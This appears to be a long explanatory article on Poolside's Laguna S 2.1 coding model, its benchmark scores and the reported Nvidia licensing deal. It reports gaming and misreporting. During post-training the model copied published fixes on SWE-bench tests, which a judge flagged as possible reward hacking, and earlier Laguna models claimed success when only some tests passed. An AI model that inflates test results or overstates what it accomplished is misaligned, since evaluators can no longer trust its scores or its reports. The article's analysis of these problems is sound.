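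The post-training data covered 409,000 environments, each a task with whatever the model needs to attempt it. About 168,000 were ordinary software engineering tasks and 83,000 were tasks in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. The remaining 158,000 were of other kinds, including some that didn't involve an agent. Poolside took tasks from open-source projects, generated others and bought some from data vendors.

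The second-largest source of software tasks, after real commits, was merged pull requests, which are changes that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted. For the terminal tasks, AI agents built whole environments from a short starting description. In a new kind of task, the model received an unfamiliar project and had to install everything it depended on until its tests ran. Poolside needs this skill to turn more projects into environments, so a model that learns it can help make training material for the next model.

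### Did persistence make the difference?

Earlier Laguna models would report success when only some of the tests passed, or drop an approach shortly before it worked. Pengming Wang, Poolside's co-head of applied research, credits S 2.1's gains to better habits more than to greater intelligence. The model checks its work more, makes fewer assumptions and keeps going.

Poolside encouraged this in training by giving the model much longer time limits, more tokens per turn and more turns per task than before. It also ran the same tasks in several harnesses so that the model would not learn habits that work in only one.

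Poolside published a session in which S 2.1 built a simple browser engine from an empty folder, in 50 minutes and 181 steps. The model can't see images, so it checked its pages by running a real browser in the background and comparing the two browsers' pixel values. In another session, a researcher had it speed up Poolside's harness. After 20 attempts, the best version was 5.2% faster and allocated about 70% less memory.

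A third example is mathematical. Erdős problem 397 concerns the numbers B(k), each of which counts the ways to choose k things out of 2k. Four mathematicians asked in 1975 whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of these numbers equals another such product, with every k different. In 68 minutes S 2.1 found an infinite family, one case for each n from zero up:

B(11+10n) × B(14+12n) × B(18+15n) × B(22+20n) = B(12+10n) × B(13+12n) × B(17+15n) × B(23+20n)

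Going from B(k) to B(k+1) multiplies the value by 2(2k+1)/(k+1). The left side has this extra factor at k = 13+12n and k = 17+15n, and the right side has it at k = 11+10n and k = 22+20n. The product of each pair of factors is 10(8n+9)/(5n+6), so the two sides are equal.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the problem in January 2026. Poolside argues that S 2.1 could not have copied the answer, because its knowledge ends in November 2025. Better evidence that it didn't copy is that its solution uses eight indices, while GPT-5.2 Pro's uses six. The sandbox had no Python, so S 2.1 ran its searches in Perl.

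Kant told Latent Space that the improvement comes "entirely" from post-training. The scores partly support this. M.1 scored 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and S 2.1 scored 70.2%, even though M.1 has almost twice as many total parameters, so size can't explain that difference. The comparison with XS 2.1 is less clear, because S 2.1 had the same pre-training data but is three and a half times larger and also had the new post-training. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Poolside would have to give a model of XS 2.1's size the same post-training as S 2.1.

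### What the scores measure

In SWE-bench Multilingual, a model fixes real problems in open-source projects written in languages other than Python, and hidden tests check the fix. SWE-Bench Pro works the same way, but requires longer and harder changes. Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the model a terminal and a task such as building a program or repairing a server setup, then checks the result. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has long coding tasks that are hard to solve partially.

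Poolside ran all four benchmarks in pool, its own harness, and allowed up to 500 steps. It attempted each task four times (three for DeepSWE) and averaged the results, so a task solved in three of four attempts counts as 0.75. For rival models it used the highest score published by a reputable source, which favors the rivals. But it let the Terminal-Bench containers use up to three times the usual memory and storage. Poolside did this to stop its system from interrupting jobs, but the extra memory could also keep an attempt from failing because it ran out.

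The harness is a larger uncertainty for DeepSWE, whose official leaderboard uses a simple one called mini-swe-agent. Poolside doesn't think its own harness, pool, gave S 2.1 much of an advantage, because many other models reportedly do as well or better in mini-swe-agent than in their makers' harnesses. But S 2.1 trained mostly on Poolside's tools and sometimes has trouble with unfamiliar ones, so it might well score lower in mini-swe-agent.

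S 2.1 has a thinking mode, on by default, in which it reasons at length before and between actions. The last column below shows the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Test | Score, thinking off → on | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71% → 78.5% | 23,000 → 101,000 | 32,000 → 129,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% → 59.4% | 24,000 → 141,000 | 45,000 → 237,000 |
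| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.4% → 70.2% | 80,000 → 129,000 | 132,000 → 184,000 |
| DeepSWE | 16.5% → 40.4% | 99,000 → 249,000 | 600,000 → 616,000 |

Thinking raises the score on ordinary repairs by a few points but makes each solved task four or five times as expensive, so a user with routine bugs to fix may be better off turning it off. On DeepSWE, it more than doubles the score and adds almost nothing to the cost per solved task. An average DeepSWE attempt would take about two hours on a Spark, a desktop machine, at 30 to 40 tokens a second, not counting the time to run commands.

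Poolside called S 2.1 the West's most capable open-weight model, which was true on these coding tests in July. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (56.4%) and Inkling (63.8%), a model with eight times as many parameters from the American lab Thinking Machines. Poolside's press release wrongly said that no Western lab had released an open-weight model of this size in 11 months. Poolside's own charts include two, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4, from the French lab Mistral. S 2.1 easily beat both, which scored 38.6% and 21.4% respectively.

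In Poolside's full Terminal-Bench ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, almost 19 points higher than Laguna S 2.1. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* reported a smaller gap to closed models, roughly 10 to 15 points. That matches the press release, which compared S 2.1 only with cheaper closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

### The fixes it found online

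The copying that Poolside found on the SWE-bench tests developed during post-training. The share of attempts that its judge, calibrated on attempts people had labeled, flagged as possible reward hacking rose from under 2% to over 50%. Staff who read the flagged attempts found that the model had researched the problem and applied the published fix, as a persistent model with internet access eventually will. They found nothing devious in the attempts.

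Poolside comments that this is good behavior in practice, and a developer should indeed use a fix that someone has already made. But a test score is supposed to predict how the model will do on problems that nobody has solved yet, and copied fixes are little evidence of that.

The instruction not to use solutions from the internet brought the flagged rate back below 2% on most tests but did not work reliably on ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Staff also checked flagged cases by hand, and expert annotators read every attempt in one high-scoring Terminal-Bench run.

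If S 2.1 still cheated in 2% of attempts and passed each time, its score could be up to two points too high. On SWE-bench Multilingual it leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 2.3 points and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max by 0.2, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better. The DeepSWE result is the least likely of the four to be inflated this way, because Poolside turned off internet access for that test.

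The episode also explains why Poolside published its trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's output, the commands it ran and their results. It shows whether the model wrote the fixes or copied them, which a score of 78.5% doesn't. The Chinese trade journalist 钟 (2026), in *Poolside发布Laguna S 2.1*, reports that the team encouraged the community to look for flaws. The archive includes failed attempts, though an attempt that ran out of time may have left no record. Because the training data is private, the archive can't show whether the model had seen a similar task in training.

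Poolside also judges its own models by reading these records. Kant said he had just spent ten hours of an eleven-hour flight reading them.

### Known weaknesses and outside tests

Poolside listed S 2.1's faults when it released the model. The model can think for a very long time before it makes progress, especially on competition mathematics, and users can't set a level of effort between full thinking and none. It can also misuse tools in other developers' harnesses, though it usually recovers once the harness rejects the call.

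Another fault concerns tools that expect a structured list. In JSON, the usual format for such lists, a quotation mark inside a piece of text needs a backslash before it:

```
valid:    ["print(\"hello\")"]
invalid:  ["print("hello")"]
```

S 2.1 sometimes leaves out the backslashes or adds them in the wrong place, so the harness can't read the request. This can easily happen when the model edits a file, because code is full of quotation marks.

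There has been little outside testing. On NC-Bench, a small benchmark of general skills, S 2.1 scores 80.0% overall and XS 2.1 scores 75.4%. S 2.1 gets 98.8% for using tools but only 33.3% for following rules, where the much smaller XS 2.1 gets 46.6%. Training a model to reach its goal by any route that works might make it worse at respecting restrictions, but one small benchmark can't establish that. Early community tests that 钟 describes found S 2.1 very good at deep programming tasks and weaker at web pages and vector graphics, as one would expect of a model that can't view its visual output.

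### Users, products and the missing business model

By Poolside's count, S 2.1 processed 450 billion tokens in its first seven days, four times as many as M.1 and XS.2 together in their first week. Usage peaked at 102 billion tokens on the second day, and demand exceeded the GPU capacity Poolside had set aside. By the end of July, people had downloaded Laguna weights more than 1.1 million times.

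Kant told Latent Space that making a business out of open weights is a "big open-ended question that we do not fully have the answer to yet." At OpenRouter's paid rates of $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens, the 450 billion tokens used in the first week would have brought in $45,000 to $90,000, and OpenRouter also offered the model for free. Kant estimates that the computing power behind Poolside's models costs $150 million to $200 million a year, or about $3 million to $4 million a week.

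Kant argues that open models can win customers. Most knowledge work, he says, depends more on persistence than on brilliant connections between distant fields. If so, beyond some size, a bigger model isn't worth its price for accounting, legal work or ordinary programming. Kant used to think that size was extremely far off, but S 2.1 made him wonder whether it might be one, five or ten trillion parameters, a size many companies could reach. He calls this argument hopeful and self-serving. Even if he is right, it is unclear how much Poolside would earn, because he expects intelligence to become a commodity, and sellers of commodities earn thin margins.

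Poolside could still charge for services around the model, as it had with malibu, because large organizations pay for installation, support and training on their own code even when the weights are free. It bought Fern Labs, whose team had built long-running agents for high-stakes uses. Poolside combined that team's work with models and systems that run inside a customer's security boundary, which suited the customers it already had.

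Poolside then released Poolside Desktop Assistant on July 28. The Mac app runs several coding agents at once, each in its own copy of the project so they don't overwrite one another's work. One agent can plan a change and hand the session to another to write it. With XS 2.1 the app can work entirely offline. It also accepts a user's existing subscription to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini, and those requests don't pass through Poolside. So a developer could use the app every day without running a Laguna model. That makes the app easier to try and gets Poolside's software onto developers' computers, but it doesn't by itself bring in money.

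### Where S 2.1 stands in late 2026

Less than four weeks after its release, S 2.1 was probably no longer the best coding model that fits on a desktop. On August 17, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's new Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on a broad index of model ability, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. In Poolside's July ranking, Luna was more than 14 points ahead of S 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The index covers much more than coding, so the comparison is indirect. S 2.1 still has an advantage in speed because it uses 8.5 billion parameters per token, while the Qwen model appears to use all 27 billion.

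The leading models have pulled further ahead of S 2.1. In September Cognition listed GPT-6 Astra at 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.1% on DeepSWE, where S 2.1 scored 70.2% and 40.4%. Kimi K3, whose weights are also public, scored 88.3% and 68.5%. By then the best models had similar scores near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The newer Terminal-Bench 4 separated them much better, with GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% and Kimi K3 at 21.5%.

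S 2.1 would probably score in single digits on the newer Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's older model, SWE-1.7, scored only 7.6% on that test, although it was well above S 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 81.5%, and a little below it on DeepSWE, at 37.7%.

Open models in general look weaker on harder tests. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026), the independent firm behind the index Willison cited, released a new version that bases most of the score on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the top open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though its weights had not yet been released. Among the models that people could download, two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, led.

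Kant told Latent Space in July that Poolside could succeed only by training models as large as its competitors', and that calling itself king of small open models would be an evasion. One competing model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 24 times as many as S 2.1. Poolside still had only its H200s to train on.

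## The $6 billion agreement with Nvidia, term by term

On August 20, 2026, thirty days after Poolside released Laguna S 2.1, the startup newsletter Newcomer published the terms of an agreement between Poolside and Nvidia, having obtained a letter from Poolside to its investors. Bloomberg and The Information then ran their own stories. The Information cited Newcomer's post, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, so its story was not independent confirmation, although Forkast describes both stories as confirmation. The Wall Street Journal also reviewed the letter.

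Several newsrooms covered the deal, but almost everything known about it comes from one document. Anonymous sources, who supplied most of the figures for the failed $2 billion round, contributed little here. Neither company had publicly confirmed the terms when the stories appeared. *Nvidia to pay US$6B to Inovia-backed Poolside AI to license tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Poolside did not respond to a request for comment. TNW refers to a license "announced on Friday," but the same article notes that Nvidia had not commented and Poolside had not published the letter.

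The letter is fairly strong evidence for the terms, since a company that misstates them to its shareholders risks being sued. It is weaker evidence for how to characterize the deal as a whole, because Poolside also wanted those shareholders to think it had done well.

| Term | What Poolside told investors | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| License | $6 billion for non-exclusive use of the Model Factory | Duration, exact contents, payment dates |
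| Staff | Nvidia offers jobs to 109 employees | Their pay, and how many accepted |
| Equity | Nvidia invests $1 billion at $12 billion pre-money | Any board seat or special rights |
| Founders | They stay at Poolside | How long they have committed to stay |
| Payout | The $6 billion goes to investors by the end of 2027 | How Poolside will divide it |

### The license and its price

Because the license is non-exclusive, Poolside still owns the Model Factory, can keep using it and can sell the same rights to another company. The right to resell has limited value, because a second customer would want engineers who could explain the software, and most of those engineers probably have offers from Nvidia.

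The $6 billion fee is hard to explain as a price for software. Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that it wasn't clear why Nvidia was paying so much, and Nvidia has not explained. The fee is about 9.6 times the roughly $626 million Poolside had raised through 2024, which had to pay for chips, salaries and several generations of models as well as the Model Factory. Nvidia already trains its own models and could presumably have built similar tools for far less, though it would have needed time.

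A better explanation is that the fee had to satisfy Poolside's shareholders. Ten months earlier they had been discussing a valuation of $12 billion, and they were now about to lose most of the team that justified it. They were unlikely to accept that for only the cost of rewriting the software. Poolside's plan to give the $6 billion to its investors, rather than spend it on the chips it had lacked since losing its cluster, supports this explanation.

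Nvidia could easily afford the fee. In a quarterly report filed on August 26, Nvidia (2026) gave its revenue for the 13 weeks to July 26 as $96.2 billion, so $6 billion is less than six days of sales. The fee is much larger relative to Nvidia's research and development budget, which was $7.1 billion for the same 13 weeks.

### Who gets the $6 billion

The fee is to go to investors, which could mean only the outside funds that bought shares or all shareholders, including founders and employees. Companies normally pay distributions to all shareholders, so founders and employees will probably receive part of the fee.

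The published funding rounds allow a rough estimate of the investors' shares. This estimate assumes that Poolside pays the same amount on every share, that the valuations of $526 million and $3 billion both include the money raised at the time, and that ownership has not changed since October 2024. On these assumptions, the early investors owned 24% of Poolside ($126 million ÷ $526 million) before the $500 million round, which reduced their stake to 20%.

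| Owners | Paid in | Share of company | Part of the $6 billion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and Series A investors | $126 million | 20% | $1.2 billion | 9.5 times |
| Series B investors | $500 million | 16.7% | $1.0 billion | 2 times |
| Founders, employees and others | – | 63.3% | $3.8 billion | – |

The real figures will differ. Poolside has probably issued shares since then, and startup investors often have a right to get their money back before anyone else gets paid. Federal corporate tax, at 21%, could also take $1.26 billion of the $6 billion fee, less whatever Poolside's past losses offset. Still, the estimate shows that the average return of 9.6 times would overstate the return for the largest round. Investors who joined in October 2024 might double their money in about three years, and they would keep their shares.

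Nvidia was one of those investors, so a little of its own fee should come back to it.

Poolside said in the letter that the $6 billion would go to investors and that the $1 billion was an investment in the company. Autobound (2026), a site for salespeople, instead cites a French outlet for the claim that the employees joining Nvidia share about $6 billion and the founders receive about $1 billion. 0dev repeats this split but calls it rumored. Someone seems to have mistaken the two sums for payments to these two groups because the $6 billion comes with the staff's departure and the $1 billion with the founders' decision to stay.

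Employees who own Poolside shares may well receive a lot of money, but they would get it as shareholders, whether or not they join Nvidia.

The fee per job offer, about $55 million ($6 billion divided by 109), is misleading because nobody is paid that amount. The $6 billion goes to Poolside, partly for software, and then to its owners. Nvidia will pay the people it hires separately, in salary and presumably in Nvidia stock, on terms that neither company has published. The $55 million is at most a measure of how much Nvidia was willing to spend per person to get both the team and its tools.

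### A thirteenth of the company

The $12 billion valuation is "pre-money," meaning it excludes the new investment. Adding Nvidia's $1 billion makes the company worth $13 billion on paper, so Nvidia's new shares are 1/13 of it, or about 7.7%. Every earlier shareholder's stake shrinks by the same proportion. Nvidia's total stake will be somewhat larger because this is its second investment in Poolside, after the Series B round, according to Dataconomy.

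The $12 billion valuation and Nvidia's $1 billion both date from the failed round, as Reuters described it in October 2025. The valuation then was for a company with its whole research team and a contract for 40,000 new chips. By August 2026, the chips were gone, the data center business was a separate company, and most of the researchers were probably about to leave.

The $12 billion valuation includes the $6 billion fee only if Nvidia's new shares receive part of the payout. In that case, the business itself is worth $6 billion, twice the 2024 figure. If the new shares get nothing, Nvidia has valued the remaining business at the full $12 billion, which would be a very high price for a company that had not yet made its new plan public.

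Either way, the valuation is poor evidence of what an independent investor would pay. Nvidia negotiated the fee, the job offers and the share price with Poolside at about the same time, so it could concede on one to gain on another. The last $1 billion of valuation cost Nvidia little, since at $11 billion pre-money it would have received 8.3% of Poolside instead of 7.7%.

The $1 billion matters more to Poolside's daily business than the $6 billion because Poolside can keep it. At Kant's estimate of what the existing chips cost, the $1 billion would pay for five to almost seven years of computing. It would cover only half of what Poolside had needed for the cluster it lost.

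Sources report different sizes for the deal. Forkast calls it a $7 billion deal, which is the correct total of the fee and the investment Nvidia pays. Autobound values it at $12 billion, but that is Poolside's pre-money valuation, not an amount anyone is paying.

### The 109 offers

In July, Kant had said Poolside had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers combined. Nvidia made offers to 109 people, who PYMNTS says helped make Laguna, so the two groups probably overlap a great deal. If everyone who got an offer was in Kant's count, at most five of those engineers and researchers did not get one.

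Poolside also employs people Kant wasn't counting, such as the staff who sell to large customers and get the system working inside their networks. Their number is not public. It is also unclear whether his figure includes engineers who work on the desktop app and other products, so more than five technical people may remain.

TNW reports that all three founders are staying at Poolside, presumably counting Margarida Garcia along with Warner and Kant. In deals of this kind, the leaders usually join the buyer, with or without the engineers. Latent Space called this one a "reverse-execuhire" because the team is moving to Nvidia without the founders.

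Some people may decline Nvidia's offers. Poolside recruited many of its researchers outside the Bay Area and let them work remotely, and some may not want to join a company as large as Nvidia. Kant said few had left before, but Poolside was then training increasingly large models. Anyone who declines now would be staying for a plan the founders had not made public.

Poolside keeps the Model Factory and, as far as is known, its 10,000 or so H200 chips. A small crew could probably keep the system running for a while because much of it is automatic. But it still needs people to decide what to train next and work out why a run has gone wrong, and the people who did those jobs now have offers.

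### "Not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire"

Poolside described the agreement to investors in these words. The first half is accurate, based on the reported terms. In an acquisition, the buyer gets control of the company or ownership of its assets. Nvidia instead gets the right to use the software and a small minority of the shares, while Poolside continues under its founders.

Nvidia may still account for the deal much like an acquisition, as it seems to have done with a similar license from the chip company Groq. Nvidia agreed to that license in December 2025, for $20 billion according to TNW, and its August report lists the unpaid part as "accrued purchase consideration." All the patents and licensed technology on Nvidia's books had cost only $557 million, so the Groq license can't be among them. Most of it is probably in Nvidia's $21.1 billion of goodwill, which is what a buyer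 pays for a business beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately.

The second half of Poolside's description is harder to accept. An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. Nvidia isn't buying Poolside, so the deal isn't an acquihire in the narrow sense. But Nvidia is making job offers to nearly as many people as built Poolside's models, as part of the same package that pays Poolside's owners. For the research team, the practical difference is small. The agreement fits the usual meaning of "reverse acquihire," a deal in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company.

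Poolside could fairly reply that Nvidia is also getting real software. The license and the job offers are each worth much more with the other. The program is very large, and few people besides Poolside's engineers know how to run it. If Nvidia hired the engineers without the license, they couldn't use the code they had written, and Poolside might sue if they rebuilt it too closely from memory. With both, they can keep working with their own tools on far more chips.

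It isn't clear from the terms reported in the press whether Nvidia still owes the full $6 billion if most of the 109 decline. If it does, Poolside is right to present the deal as mainly a license, but if the fee depends on how many people accept, Nvidia is mainly paying for the team.

### What Nvidia has disclosed since

As of early December 2026, it is not publicly known whether the agreement has closed or how many of the 109 accepted. Nvidia's financial reports contain only indirect evidence.

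Nvidia's August 26 report came six days after Newcomer's story, but its figures stop at July 26. Its notes on commitments and intangible assets don't mention Poolside, though they do describe one August deal, a set of guarantees worth up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Ohio. The Poolside fee is less than 2% of Nvidia's $320 billion in total assets, so it may have been too small to require mention.

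Nvidia also reported $25 billion of commitments to invest in AI developers and other private companies, without listing them. Its derivatives include a $1 billion "equity forward contract," an agreement to trade shares at a later date. The amount matches the planned investment in Poolside, but it is a round number, so the contract could easily relate to a different deal.

On November 17 Nvidia published results for the quarter that ended on October 25, the first to include the weeks after the agreement. Poolside doesn't appear in the main figures either. Operating expenses rose only from $8.4 billion to $9.2 billion, and the gross margin hardly moved, so Nvidia can't have charged a $6 billion fee against that quarter's profit. Either the deal had not closed by October 25, or Nvidia recorded the license as an asset, as it apparently did with Groq's.

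Nvidia may also pay Poolside in installments, as it has with Groq. Nvidia still owed $3.9 billion for the Groq license in January 2026 and paid $2.9 billion of it over the next six months. A similar schedule would help explain why Poolside gave itself until the end of 2027 to pay its investors.

### What Poolside does now

Poolside announced a large restructuring of its business in the letter, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed by ServerNews' *NVIDIA выплатит Poolside за лицензию $6 млрд* (2026). The founders added that they were "not ready to share the updated vision."

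Poolside's bank and defense contractor customers bought a system that runs inside their own networks, so it won't stop working because engineers leave, and they can keep the Laguna weights for free. They are less certain to get new models and support, which some customers already found limited in 2024. A contractor that wanted to keep using Laguna could now hire another firm to maintain it, or ask Nvidia to do it.

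The larger Laguna model is in a similar position. Its training run was due to end about two days after the news broke, and it is not publicly known whether it did. Even after a perfect run, the model would have needed weeks of post-training, and the people who do that work were probably among those with offers. Poolside could publish the unfinished model for others to complete, which would suit Kant's wish for more labs. Nvidia would be well placed to finish the model, with Poolside's software and much of its team. But the license as reported covers the Model Factory, and there is no mention of an unreleased model in the published terms.

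In the letter, the founders hint clearly at what they will work on next. They expect open models to make human-level ability a commodity, but not superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond any person's. They divide valuable problems into two kinds. Problems that can be solved with enough thinking are "intelligence bound," and the founders include software and accounting among them. Others are "experiment bound," and their example is curing cancer. They argue that 100,000 of the brightest people in the world would probably never manage it without experiments to show them when they were wrong. They expect the profits to come from experiment-bound problems, and intelligence-bound work to become "a low margin commodity."

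This is a striking thing for a coding company to tell its shareholders, because it amounts to giving up on margins in its own market. It also fits the founders' earlier argument for reinforcement learning, which was based on how easy it is to get feedback by running code. That ease also helped make coding a crowded market. If feedback is the scarce resource, a company might do better in markets where feedback is hard to get and few competitors can get it.

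The letter separates the two kinds of problem too sharply. A better scientist needs fewer experiments because she picks the informative ones, so more intelligence helps with cancer too. Plenty of software also depends on facts about users and machines that nobody can work out by thinking. The argument also doesn't explain why Poolside would be good at the second kind of problem. Its environments can test a bug fix in minutes, while testing a cancer drug on patients takes years and needs laboratories, hospitals and regulators. The company has no known record in any of these, and $1 billion would not fund much drug development.

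The founders seem to think they have time. They told investors that the world is less than 0.1% of the way through the transition to AI, a figure that can only be a guess. Poolside Infrastructure Company kept hiring for the Texas data center and named a chief financial officer the week the letter came out.

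## The model Nvidia wants: Nemotron against DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Poolside's founders expected open models to turn coding into a low-margin business. Nvidia was paying their company $6 billion to help build a bigger open model. On August 22, two days after Newcomer published the terms, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia wants an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026).

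KOCPC's *NVIDIA invests $6 billion in Poolside to build top-tier open-source AI models* (2026) describes Nvidia developing that rival under its license from Poolside. 권 likewise writes that Nvidia will put the roughly 100 engineers it hires to work on Nemotron. The deal is often summarized as Nvidia paying Poolside to build the model, and the title of KOCPC's article can be read that way. But neither account mentions a commission for Poolside, which would be poorly placed to carry one out because most of its research team holds offers from Nvidia.

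Poolside told its investors that the license covers the Model Factory, and the weights of its Laguna models are free. 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, citing Bloomberg, instead describes the $6 billion as a fee for Poolside's models.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). Both use the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice.

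DeepSeek updated Flash at the end of July and Pro in mid-August. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) lists the new Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes. Pro probably grew because DeepSeek added a module for speculative decoding, in which a small helper guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. The same kind of module increases Flash from 284 billion to 304 billion parameters.

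Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, at first only through its API. The label "2.8T-A50B" indicates that 50 billion parameters are active for each token, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion. The higher figure is probably right, because K3's weights are now public and anyone can check how many experts the model uses. At that figure, K3 needs about twice as much computation per token as V4 Pro. Its license allows commercial use with restrictions, such as requiring larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

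| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 2.8T / 104B | 1.6T / 49B | 284B / 13B |
| License | Kimi K3 License | MIT | MIT |
| Price per million tokens, in / out | $3.00 / $15.00 | $1.32 / $3.96 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| Artificial Analysis index, summer 2026 | 57 | 44 (April preview) | 50 (July update) |

The V4 Pro prices are from i-SCOOP, which says DeepSeek halves them during off-peak hours. The Flash prices and score are from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

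K3's score of 57 put it third in the index in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The DeepSeek score of 44 is for a preview that DeepSeek has since replaced, so the two DeepSeek scores don't show that the small model is better than the large one.

K3 is also a poor example of a cheap Chinese model. Artificial Analysis paid $0.94 per task to run it, against $1.04 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro preview. DeepSeek changed its pricing on August 16, so the $0.04 figure may be out of date, but DeepSeek was clearly competing on price in a way that Moonshot was not.

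K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor K2.6, but its "hallucination rate" also rose, from 39% to 51%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. Out of 100 questions, K2.6 got 33 right and about 26 wrong (39% of the other 67), while K3 got 46 right and about 28 wrong (51% of the other 54). So K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers than K2.6, but it declined to answer much less often, about 26 times instead of 41.

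Anyone can download these models, but few have the hardware to run the largest ones. V4 Pro takes up 893 gigabytes and needs at least seven H200 chips, which in practice means a standard eight-chip server. K3 would take up about 1,470 gigabytes if compressed to the same degree, and would need two such servers.

### Why companies outside China use them

Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the crypto exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg report that Tao cites. Bloomberg pointed to aggressive pricing. At the prices above, with no discount for text the provider has already processed, a coding agent job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $45 on K3, about $17 on V4 Pro and $1.68 on V4 Flash.

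The companies host the models on local servers, so their customers' data doesn't have to go to DeepSeek or Moonshot. This removes the most obvious objection to using a Chinese supplier, though the weights could still have unwanted behavior trained into them. Governments use Chinese models too. Malaysia's Communications Ministry runs DeepSeek on servers in the country, and Singapore's national AI program chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its latest regional model. Other companies, like Cognition with SWE-2, want a strong model they can train further.

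Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, up from low single digits in late 2024. Tao reports this in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese technology. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times and a single download can serve millions of people. But the rise is too large for these distortions to explain.

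American users of these Chinese models face the risk of a ban. In July the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. A ban would also send many companies looking for an American substitute, which Poolside had hoped to provide with Laguna.

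Nvidia opposed a ban. Huang called open models like Kimi "excellent," Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on July 22 in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*. Nvidia also offers competing models on its own site, where it began hosting the updated V4 Pro on August 24 (NVIDIA, 2026), two days after the Journal reported Nvidia's plan to build a rival.

### From Nemotron 3 Ultra to Nemotron 4

Nvidia had been working on that rival since well before it approached Poolside's staff. In early 2025 it concluded that American open models were far behind the leading Chinese ones, according to *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Nvidia's largest model so far, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026 with 550 billion parameters. It was among the best American open models but not as good as the best Chinese ones. Kimi K3, which came out six weeks later,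 was five times as large.

On August 11 Nvidia unveiled a smaller addition, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The same day, The Information reported that employees working on the next generation, Nemotron 4, expected its largest version to have at least 1 trillion parameters and to be ready as early as late fall. Nvidia confirmed only that it was working on Nemotron 4, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026).

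A model with a trillion parameters would still be only about a third of K3's size. It would not necessarily score much lower, though, since V4 Flash is a tenth of K3's size and scored within seven points of it.

Accounts differ on how far the work had got by August. Reuters wrote that Nvidia had yet to complete final training, while another account said Nvidia had not started it but had settled some of the data and the architecture. Either way, the Poolside team would be joining a project whose basic design was partly fixed. Poolside's tools for mixing pre-training data could help only if pre-training was still ahead. Its code-execution environments and reinforcement learning experience would be useful in any case, because they are used after pre-training.

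Nvidia was already collecting such environments from other companies. The startup Prime Intellect supplied 300,000 simulated environments for Nemotron 4, and Cognition was discussing contributing coding data. Poolside used 409,000 environments in the post-training of Laguna S 2.1. If the two companies count environments in roughly the same way, adding Poolside's could more than double Nvidia's collection, though these counts don't measure quality.

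Nvidia differs most from Poolside in computing power. At the end of January 2026 it had committed about $27 billion to cloud services, with contracts running past its 2032 fiscal year. It sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of them back for its own research. Spread evenly over six years, $27 billion is $4.5 billion a year, more than 20 times Kant's estimate of what Poolside's chips cost. That money covers all of Nvidia's AI research, including robots and self-driving cars, and Nemotron's share is unknown. A tenth of that yearly amount would still be at least twice Poolside's whole computing budget.

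### The Nemotron Coalition

In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, whose members work with it on Nemotron's training data, design and evaluation. Early participants included Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines, the code editor company Cursor and Reflection AI, an American startup that develops open models.

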